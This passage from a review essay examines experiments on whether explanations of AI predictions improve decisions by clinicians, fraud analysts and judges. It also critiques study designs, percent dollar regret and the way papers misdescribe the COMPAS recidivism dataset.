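The eye tracking also showed that explanations take effort. Dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points per image with explanations than without: 16.7 versus 14.2 when they agreed with the AI, and 22.7 versus 19.6 when they disagreed. So they did not ignore the explanations, though looking at more points doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

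### Lung scans read twice

The most impressive figures come from a study with a much weaker design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without help and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. The paper attributes both improvements to the heatmaps.

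Two other causes could produce the same result. First, the radiologists had already seen every image, and a second reading can make people faster and help them fix mistakes. Second, the heatmaps hinted at the network's prediction, since a bright spot on a nodule strongly suggests that the network suspects cancer. By the published counts, the version of the network tested on 912 images got 905 right, or 99.2%. A radiologist who had just copied those answers would have gained 2.5 of the 3.2 points. The study has no arm with the AI's answer alone, so nobody can tell whether the heatmaps added anything.

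The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The network's test set of 912 images came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. If the radiologists read the same set, 96.7% accuracy means about 30 wrong images per radiologist, and 99.9% means about one. Images from one patient look alike, so a radiologist who misjudges one will often misjudge others from that patient. Almost the whole improvement could come from a single patient whom the radiologists misjudged the first time and judged correctly the second.

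The study is reasonable evidence that radiologists can work with this system without performing worse, at least when the system is nearly always right. It doesn't show that the heatmaps were useless, and it included too few wrong predictions to show how they affect radiologists' decisions when the network makes a mistake.

### Insulin doses and faulty explanations

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included the rarest kind of arm, in which clinicians see a faulty explanation. The AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It can also list the ten factors that most influenced the dose, such as the previous day's blood sugar. It identifies them using an attribution method related to SHAP that accounts for pairs of factors.

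Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 past cases in three rounds at least a week apart. The researchers did not tell them the cases would repeat. The error in the table is the average distance from the dose that a panel of three specialists recommended.

| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

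The improvement from 1.14 unaided to 0.89 with the AI and its explanation is statistically significant, and the paper's abstract emphasizes it. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89, which is the incremental effect of the explanation, is not significant, though with eight clinicians this is weak evidence either way. The explanation round also came last, so practice could have contributed. The four junior clinicians were significantly more accurate with the AI and its explanation than without any help, while the four senior clinicians hardly changed.

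In ten further tests, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled versions made medical sense by accident. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most. So the clinicians were reading the explanations, and the benefit depended on their content.

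The measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, which makes the result harder to interpret. A clinician who becomes less sure of a good dose after seeing a nonsensical explanation scores lower, even though the patient gets the same dose. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately would be better for a safety test.

The genuine explanations also have a problem. Doctors who reviewed early versions found some of them medically unreasonable. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The explanation listed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, but a doctor would take it as a reason for a higher one. The team added rules for this and other cases that pushed the explanations in the medically sensible direction. Afterwards, the overlap between the ten listed factors and the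 experts' choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

These rules changed the explanation method but not the AI that chooses the dose. If the AI really did misread the rise in blood sugar, the corrected explanation hides a fault, and the experts couldn't have discovered this because they rated only how well the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. The study tested nonsensical explanations, which a careful clinician might notice, but it did not test the most dangerous combination, a bad dose with a sensible explanation.

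### What clinicians like

Some studies ask clinicians what they think of explanations without measuring any decisions. In the pilot study *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) showed 15 pathologists five kinds of heatmap for an AI that assigns Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. The pathologists rated Grad-CAM++ the highest, and most found both the AI and the explanations helpful. Manz and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve usefulness and acceptance.

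The study supports the part about acceptance, but it can't show that heatmaps are useful in the sense of improving grading, because it did not compare grades with and without them. The researchers also chose ten slides on which the AI was generally accurate, so the study could not show whether heatmaps would make pathologists accept a wrong grade.

Surgeons were less enthusiastic about heatmaps. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about an AI that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery, where blood vessels and nerves lie very close to the tumor. The surgeons rated five kinds of additional information from 1 to 5.

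| Display | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Closest training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

Saliency maps came last, although the differences among the bottom three could be due to chance. When the surgeons ranked the displays by preference, they clearly preferred both certainty displays to no extra information, but the evidence that they preferred saliency maps to nothing was weak (P = 0.071). A surgeon looking at an outlined artery wants to know whether the outline is right, and a certainty score addresses this more directly than a map of the pixels that influenced the AI's output. The preference for certainty displays agrees with the chest X-ray results of Chapagai and colleagues, in which the models' confidence was a better guide to errors than their heatmaps.

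But the surgeons' satisfaction is weak evidence about use in an operating room. They looked at mock-ups on a single still image, with certainty values and colors that the researchers made up to look plausible. A real certainty score can be badly wrong, and the dermatologists in the first melanoma study did not trust the AI any less when its stated certainty was low.

### Recent designs and live care

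Newer studies focus more on automation bias, but they don't necessarily isolate the effect of explanations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians speak with simulated patients who have conditions that are hard to diagnose. The researchers compare consultations with and without AI help, and count how often physicians submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion from the AI. This is a good way to measure overreliance. Adding a third group that received explanations along with the AI help would show how much the explanations change it.

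*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) has a weaker design for this purpose. Doctors judge 20 chest X-rays. Right after judging each one, they see the AI's marking of it and decide whether to order a CT scan. The possible answers include "the AI made me drop the CT", so doctors have to judge what caused their decision. People are often unsure why they changed their minds, and with a comparison group the study would not need to ask them.

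No published trial seems to have randomized whether clinicians treating real patients saw explanations with AI advice. The insulin system from He and colleagues has been running in a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, but their experiment used past records. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) tested an AI on lesions from current patients at several German centers and found it better than dermatologists on the main measure. The study did not examine explanations or whether the AI changed how dermatologists treated patients.

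### When explanations helped

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the second melanoma study, where the AI was accurate and the explanation was brief and used features that dermatologists already look for. The gain was small, though, and may have come from seeing the images twice. The insulin study also suggests a benefit but can't confirm it. In both studies, the explanation named something a clinician could check, such as a gray pattern or a blood sugar reading, whereas with a heatmap the clinician has to work out what the highlighted area means. This may plausibly explain the difference in results, but no experiment here compared the two formats directly.

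Explanations did little or nothing to help clinicians when biased models gave them bad advice, which is when explanations were most needed. This result is stronger evidence than the positive ones because the study was large and randomized. It is limited to heatmaps and to clinicians with little training in how AI fails, so better explanations or better training might still help.

The evidence that explanations make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice is weaker than people sometimes suggest. Abgrall and colleagues warn that clinicians seem less able to catch major errors when a model comes with explanations, perhaps because they have too much information. In the first melanoma study, explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions by about five points, but the data are also consistent with no effect. In the JAMA study, clinicians who saw heatmaps did slightly better with the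 biased models. However, the insulin study clearly showed that an explanation can do harm when its own content is wrong.

Experience doesn't consistently predict which clinicians benefit from explanations. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained the most from good explanations and lost the most from faulty ones. In the first melanoma study, the most experienced users of skin imaging gained the most, and those who rarely used it tended to do worse with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. The second melanoma study found no relationship between experience and benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will catch errors that junior staff miss.

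In both studies that measured confidence, clinicians were more confident when they saw explanations, but neither study found a significant gain in accuracy over the AI's output alone. A clinician who feels surer of a diagnosis may order fewer tests and seek fewer second opinions, which makes her mistakes harder to catch if her accuracy hasn't improved.

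## Fraud review: one task under simplified and realistic conditions

Two fraud-review experiments come closest to directly testing whether simplifying an evaluation changes its conclusion about explanations. Overlapping teams published them in 2021 and 2022, using the same three professional analysts, the same online retailer and the same three explanation methods. The second experiment was much closer to the analysts' normal work.

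The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the orders in between, plus a few that other rules flag, so they mostly see orders with the least conclusive scores. They can look at details such as the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history.

### The first experiment

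Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had the analysts judge 200 orders from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations came from the feature attribution methods LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, the last of which is for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, and measured accuracy.

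The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score added, and 56.5% to 59.7% with both the score and explanations, depending on the explanation method. According to the paper's abstract, all three methods improved accuracy over showing the score without explanations. None of these improvements was statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described them as significant. Pooling the three methods gives a gain of 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 15.

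The 51% accuracy was also easy to beat, because random guessing would score about the same in a sample that is half fraud. With the score, the analysts approved 77% of the orders, so they must have approved many fraudulent ones. They were probably following habits from their normal work, where fraud is much rarer.

### A closer match to the job

In the 2022 experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate among reviewed orders, about 15%. Analysts could approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each arm had 500 orders that the analysts had not seen before.

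The team also added two arms with fake explanations to check whether an explanation's content matters. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed useless ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

The last big change was to replace accuracy as the measure of success with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. Accuracy counts every error equally, whether the order is worth $20 or $2,000 and whether the error blocks a legitimate customer or approves a fraudulent order.

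### Percent dollar regret

The measure starts with what each outcome is worth to the merchant for an order of value v:

- **Approving a legitimate order** earns v now and λv from the customer's later purchases. The team set λ to 3, so the total is 4v.
- **Declining a legitimate order** loses the sale with probability β = 0.5, since the customer may pay another way, and loses the later purchases with probability δ = 0.1. The expected value is 0.5v + 0.9 × 3v = 3.2v, which is 0.8v less than approving it.
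- **Declining a fraudulent order** earns nothing and loses nothing.
- **Approving a fraudulent order** costs 3v (α = −3). The merchant refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a fee, and may attract more fraud or penalties from card companies.

Regret is 1 minus realized revenue divided by possible revenue. Let D be the total value of the legitimate orders that analysts declined, M the value of the frauds they missed, and L the value of all legitimate orders. Then

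regret = [(β + δλ)D + |α|M] / [(1 + λ)L] = (0.8D + 3M) / 4L.

The published formula adds α without changing its sign, which would count a missed fraud as a gain. This is evidently an error, because the text describes a missed fraud as a cost.

Suppose two analysts review two $100 orders, one legitimate and one fraudulent. Ana approves both and Ben declines both, so each is right half the time. But Ana's mistake costs $300 of a possible $400, while Ben's costs $80. Accuracy ranks them as equal, and regret puts Ben far ahead. With only two orders, the rankings can't fully reverse, but a third, legitimate order of $100 is enough:

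| | Accuracy, two orders | Regret, two orders | Accuracy, three orders | Regret, three orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves everything | 50% | 75% | 67% | 37.5% |
| Ben declines everything | 50% | 20% | 33% | 20% |

The parameters are estimates, based on data and on conversations with the analysts. The team reports that its findings held when it varied them.

### Results of the second experiment

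| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
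| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

No explanation method significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, and both differences were significant. These times include an assumed ten minutes for every escalated order, which accounts for about 6 of SHAP's 16 extra seconds.

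The analysts noticed that the fake explanations were bad. They rated the quality of their information lower with fake explanations than with none, but their decisions were about as good as with real ones. They saw the fake explanations last, so they may already have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help.

When the analysts saw only the score, they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time. Real explanations raised this by more than 10 percentage points but did not improve the decisions. Similarly, explanations in the first melanoma study raised clinicians' confidence more than their accuracy.

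This result gives no evidence that SHAP helps, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same data and reports 90% intervals for regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. If we treat the two arms as independent, SHAP could have lowered regret by as much as about 2.4 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 3.4. A 2.4-point cut would remove about a quarter of the regret, which would be well worth having.

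The uncertainty is partly due to the realistic fraud rate, which leaves only about 75 frauds in 500 orders. Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds with real explanations than with the score alone, by 9 to 11 percentage points. That would be a serious drop, but it could easily be due to chance.

### Why the conclusion changed

The new measure doesn't explain why the benefit disappeared, because plain accuracy showed no significant benefit in the second experiment either. The fraud rate can't explain it alone. The published error rates from the first experiment let us calculate what its accuracy would have been at 15% fraud if the analysts had made the same kinds of mistakes equally often:

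| What analysts saw | First experiment, half fraud | First experiment, adjusted to 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

After this adjustment, four of the five arms are within three points of their results in the second experiment. The exception is the score-alone arm, which is ten points higher in the second. So the explanations seemed to help in the first experiment mostly because the analysts did unusually badly in the arm used for comparison. Chance could account for part of this, since that arm had only 200 orders. Practice and the option to escalate difficult orders could also have contributed. Because the team made all its changes at once, nobody can say how much each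 one mattered.

The adjustment shows that the fraud rate can change a conclusion. In the original figures, analysts were most accurate with the data alone, but at 15% fraud, the same error rates would make them more accurate with every explanation method than with the data alone.

The choice of measure mattered most for judging the model's score. Adding the score to the data raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.6 points but barely changed regret. With the score, analysts blocked fewer legitimate customers but caught about the same share of frauds, and a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a legitimate order of the same value. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any arm of the experiment. If fraudulent and legitimate orders are worth the same on average, that analyst's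 regret would be about 13%, worse than in any arm.

The most serious limitation is that only three analysts took part, the only ones available for this work. The team assigned orders to arms at random and checked that the differences in speed remained after allowing for differences between analysts. The results therefore support conclusions about these three people's decisions on similar orders, but they are much weaker evidence about other analysts, who may use explanations differently. The arms also came in a fixed sequence, and the analysts got no feedback on their decisions, although they told the researchers that feedback is important to how they improve at work.

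### Whether explanations could have helped

An experiment may find no benefit from explanations because they are poor or because the task leaves little room for help. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman notes that an explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction gives an ideal reasoner no new information, though it can help a person who would otherwise overlook something. She recommends first estimating how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from using the details of each case instead of always making the same decision. In fraud review, always approving gives a regret of roughly 13%, and the analysts got about 9% with the score. The details are therefore worth at least four percentage points, but nobody knows how much further an ideal decision-maker could reduce regret.

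Martin and colleagues studied a related question with simulated users. They trained a separate model on 1,000 orders to detect fraud from the information an analyst would see, then tested it on another 500. Its regret was 9.7% with the score alone, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME, and none of these differences was significant. They conclude that such simulations could help researchers choose explanations to test on people.

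The support for this is weak. Both experiments found no significant difference, but that could be because both were too small to detect one. The simulated users did best with TreeInterpreter, while the real analysts did best with no explanation. The simulations also predicted individual analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on a different task, in which volunteers did a simplified version of matching scientific papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made people more confident but significantly worse at the task. A tool designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents without explaining the model, led to better decisions than either the explanations or the model's score alone. The fraud analysts asked for similar help. They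 wanted an interface that would direct them to the relevant information, as well as context about how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

### Eight versions of Shapley values

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For feature i of a model with d features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

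where the sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and something else replaces the rest. The bracket is the change from adding feature i. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The formula leaves open what should replace the absent features. This is the choice of baseline that reordered the features in the pneumonia example. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 if the billing address is new and 0 if it isn't, and ignores everything else. In past data, half the orders had a new billing address, and the shipping address was new in exactly the same orders. For an order where both are new, the attributions are:

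| Replacement for an absent feature | Billing address | Shipping address |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (not new) | 1 | 0 |
| Values from random past orders | 0.5 | 0 |
| Values from past orders that match the features still present | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a new shipping address gets credit even though the model never uses it, because it indicates that the billing address is also new. All three rows give correct Shapley values, but the first two describe only what the model uses, while the last also reflects patterns in the data.

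In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices matter to users by comparing eight versions in an experiment with 37 people and 3,735 case reviews. Participants saw a score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons in words, then decided whether the case was risky. They also said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

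The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. An odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that someone who is right 80% of the time becomes right about 86% of the time. In the table, the baseline for confidence and accuracy is having no explanation, and for clarity, it is the average version. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Version | Replacement for an absent feature | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
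|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) |
| Uniform | Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a random past case | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) |
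| Joint-marginal | Each value drawn separately from past cases | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) |
| Conditional | Values from similar past cases | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) |

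No version significantly changed accuracy, and none reliably made people faster. According to the paper, explanations consistently increased confidence. All eight estimates are above 1, but only four clearly, and the uniform version had almost no effect. The accuracy intervals are wide. For a person who is right 80% of the time without help, the joint-marginal interval runs from about 76% to 87%.

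Confidence rose but decisions did not improve, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see as a risk of automation bias. The concern is reasonable, but they did not report whether explanations made people follow wrong scores more often, which would have measured automation bias directly.

### Proxy metrics and what people thought

The same study is some of the most direct evidence that automatic scores don't predict what users think of an explanation. The zero baseline had the best average deletion score of the eight versions, but participants found it the least clear. The filtered conditional version was best on three other measures. It concentrated on the fewest features, changed most when the prediction changed, and did best on the insertion test, which adds features back instead of removing them, but participants also found it confusing. The version they found clearest, joint-marginal,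 had unremarkable scores.

A case-by-case analysis that controlled for difficulty and experience gave a similar result. None of the automatic scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

The paper concludes that such metrics fail to predict "decision utility", but it compared them only with clarity and confidence, not with accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so there was little usefulness to predict. The result therefore supplements but doesn't replace the findings of Colin and colleagues, who measured performance and found that deletion scores failed to predict it.

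The study also provides limited evidence about professionals, because only 5 of its 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Four of the five datasets were public, including German Credit and a version of Adult. On four of the five datasets, fewer than 15% of participants said they knew the subject. More of them knew the technology, with 25 of the 37 already familiar with Shapley values.

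To make all eight versions equally fast, the team trained neural networks to approximate them. For the conditional and counterfactual versions, which raised confidence the most, the networks identified the most important feature correctly only 63% and 53% of the time, respectively. The participants may have been responding partly to approximation errors.

The four fraud studies are not independent of each other, because employees of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, co-wrote all of them, and Sérgio Jesus worked on every one. A vendor would normally prefer to find that explanations help its customers, so the commercial interest is not an obvious reason to doubt the negative results. But the first two experiments and the simulations rely on one retailer's orders from late 2019, and the explanations in every study were short lists of features. The results could differ with another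 company's analysts or a different kind of explanation.

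## Legal decisions: court judgments and reoffending scores

Researchers who study explanation methods often use a dataset called COMPAS to represent criminal justice. It is named after a commercial score that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative news organization, compiled the data to test whether the score was racially biased. Researchers later adopted the data as a general benchmark, and some have described its contents incorrectly.

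### What ProPublica collected

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists built the dataset. They used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. They used names and dates of birth to find each person's criminal record up to April 1, 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

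The outcome is a new arrest within two years, not counting minor matters such as traffic tickets. The main sample has 6,172 people, of whom 2,809 (45.5%) were arrested again. In a slightly larger sample, 45% of the black defendants who were not rearrested had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. Northpointe, which developed the score, defended it using different measures of fairness, and the dispute made the data famous.

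### Three descriptions of one dataset

Papers on explanation methods differ on who is in the dataset. The OpenXAI benchmark paper by Agarwal and colleagues lists 6,172 defendants released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) lists 18,876 defendants for the same courts and years. Carmichael and Scheirer describe defendants from Broward County.

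| Paper | Defendants | Place and period | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues (OpenXAI) | 6,172 | US state courts, 1990–2009 | Right number, wrong place and period |
| Agarwal and colleagues (*Rethinking Stability*) | 18,876 | US state courts, 1990–2009 | All wrong |
| Carmichael and Scheirer | Not given | Broward County, collected in 2016 | Correct |

The figure of 18,876 can't describe part of ProPublica's data, because the journalists started with only 18,610 people. It probably comes from a different dataset. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021), uses a "Recidivism graph" of 18,876 defendants released on bail by US state courts in 1990–2009, and does not call it COMPAS. The source may be a US Department of Justice dataset covering 151,461 defendants arrested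 in those years, which *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes. *Rethinking Stability* cites ProPublica for its COMPAS data, so either the citation or the description is wrong, and a reader can't tell which people the results are about.

It is also unclear what OpenXAI's models predict. Agarwal and colleagues describe the task as identifying defendants who are unlikely to commit a violent crime if released, and report that their two models are right about 85% of the time. If the models actually predict any new arrest, that accuracy is surprisingly high, since another team's model reached only 68% on that task. If they predict violent crime, it is little better than predicting that no one will be arrested for a violent offense. That prediction would be right for 84% of the people in ProPublica's sample for violent crime, where 652 of 4,020 (16%) were arrested for a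 violent offense.

A wrong description doesn't change faithfulness scores, but it can mislead people who read an explanation, as with the reversed codes in German Credit. If an attribution ranks prior offenses highest, a reader of the OpenXAI paper would conclude that the model uses them to predict future violence. The model may instead have learned that people with long records are often arrested again, perhaps for nonviolent offenses such as shoplifting.

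### Rearrest and reoffending

Even with the right description, the data are a poor record of who reoffends. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies the first problem, a processing error in the two-year file. Suppose two people were scored in October 2014, about 18 months before the records end, and only one was rearrested. The file includes that person but leaves out the other, because the other had not been observed for two full years. As a result, the file contains 998 rearrested people who should have been left out. Removing them lowers the rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The accuracy of the COMPAS score hardly changes, but a new model trained on the file will tend to overestimate risk. A faithful explanation can't reveal this, because it describes how the model reached its estimate, not whether the estimate is too high.

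Other problems come from the justice system itself. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that the data record arrests, while courts care about crimes. Police patrol some neighborhoods more than others, so two people who behave the same way can have different records. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that the police arrested black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests meant little, whereas a white man with three arrests looked like a serious offender. A model that counts arrests treats the two men alike. An attribution can correctly show that prior arrests raised a defendant's score, but it will still mislead a judge who takes arrests as a direct measure of criminal behavior.

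The data also fit the decision poorly. A judge deciding on pretrial release is concerned with the months before trial, but the two-year follow-up includes arrests after the case has closed. As with the rejected loan applicants missing from German Credit, nobody knows what the people who stayed in jail would have done if released. Fabris and colleagues add that the file doesn't clearly record who was detained before trial. It also lacks several of the risk factors that the COMPAS score uses, so explaining a model trained on it doesn't explain the commercial score that judges saw.

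Bao and colleagues conclude that such datasets are unsuitable as general benchmarks for claims about real-world impact. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on fairness, accepts their concerns but still reports results on COMPAS, because the method it improves on had been tested there. This is defensible because the paper presents the results as a technical comparison. It would also be defensible in a test like Carmichael and Scheirer's, since they knew the parts of their models whether or not arrests are a good measure of crime. The faults in the data matter once a paper claims that its explanations would help a court.

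### Lay people predicting rearrest

The experiment that produced the 68% model also tested whether explanations help people predict who will be rearrested. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would be rearrested, and the other half guessed whether people in the Adult census data had high or low incomes. The researchers split each half into three groups of 50: one with no AI, one shown the AI's prediction, and one shown the prediction with an explanation.

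The explanations were short rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions under which changing the person's other features would almost never change the model's prediction. For example, one rule might be that the model predicts rearrest for anyone under 25 with more than three prior offenses. Each participant judged 50 people, half of whom had been rearrested, and learned the right answer after every choice.

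On the COMPAS data, participants without AI were right 63.7% of the time, and neither the AI's predictions nor its explanations changed accuracy significantly. The AI was right in 69.2% of the cases where participants saw its prediction, so they could have gained about five percentage points by copying it. They followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve this. Of the 50 participants who saw only the prediction, 10 did better than the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. That difference could be due to chance.

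On the census data, people who saw the AI's predictions were clearly more accurate than people without AI, whether or not they also saw explanations. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy.

The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. If scores varied as much in every COMPAS arm as they did in the arm without AI, the margin of error for the difference between two arms is about ±3.6 percentage points. Explanations could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by two or three points without the experiment detecting it.

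The larger limitation is that the participants were not judges and were not doing a judge's task. They read a few facts about a stranger and guessed whether he had been arrested again. A judge at a first hearing must weigh the risk of releasing someone against the harm of jailing them, and can also set conditions such as bail or supervision. The participants also got instant feedback, which should have helped them learn when to trust the AI, whereas a judge who detains someone never finds out what that person would have done if released. Alufaisan and colleagues themselves describe the study as a human-grounded evaluation, a term from Doshi-Velez and Kim.

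### Eight judges and a counterfactual

Doshi-Velez later helped run a study, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with eight sitting state court judges who had an average of 16 years of experience. All worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on a defendant's age, current charge and seven facts about past contact with the courts. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing a court date. Local officials agree on a table that turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

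The researchers based fictional defendants on real cases from a county in Iowa. Each judge read a case and the PSA's recommendation, thought aloud, and decided on release conditions. The researchers then showed the judge counterfactual explanations and asked whether the judge wanted to change the decision. They had made these explanations by changing one of the nine facts at a time and keeping every change that altered the recommendation. For example, an explanation might be that the recommendation would have been more lenient if the defendant had had one fewer conviction.

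Yacoby and colleagues had two uses in mind. A judge who learned that a single old conviction had changed the recommendation might ask what the conviction was for, and be more lenient if the offense was nonviolent. The judge might also rely less on the recommendation if small changes moved it up and down.

The judges did neither, and the explanations did not alter their decisions. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for real updates to the defendant's record. Once they understood, they disregarded the explanations because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Explicit coaching on how to use the information made no difference. The researchers suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's actions, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past.

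The counterfactual explanations failed here because they didn't suit the judges. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for people such as loan applicants, who may be able to change their own situation. A judge can't change a defendant's record and has no reason to want to. The judges could still have learned something about the PSA from the counterfactuals, but they would have had to work out from a statement about an imaginary defendant how reliable the tool was.

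The study is too small to rule out an occasional effect, since the judges averaged 4.4 cases each in an hour, or about 35 in total. They also saw the explanation just after announcing and justifying a decision, and people may be reluctant to reverse themselves in front of an interviewer. A judge who saw the explanation together with the recommendation might use it differently. The study also could not measure whether decisions improved, because the defendants were fictional and had no outcomes.

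No trial seems to have measured how explanations affect judges' decisions in real cases. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) analyzes a randomized trial of the PSA itself in the US criminal justice system, so a trial of explanations is feasible. It could include an arm in which judges see an explanation along with the recommendation. So far, the evidence on explanations of reoffending scores comes from online workers and a few interviews.

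### Models that predict court judgments

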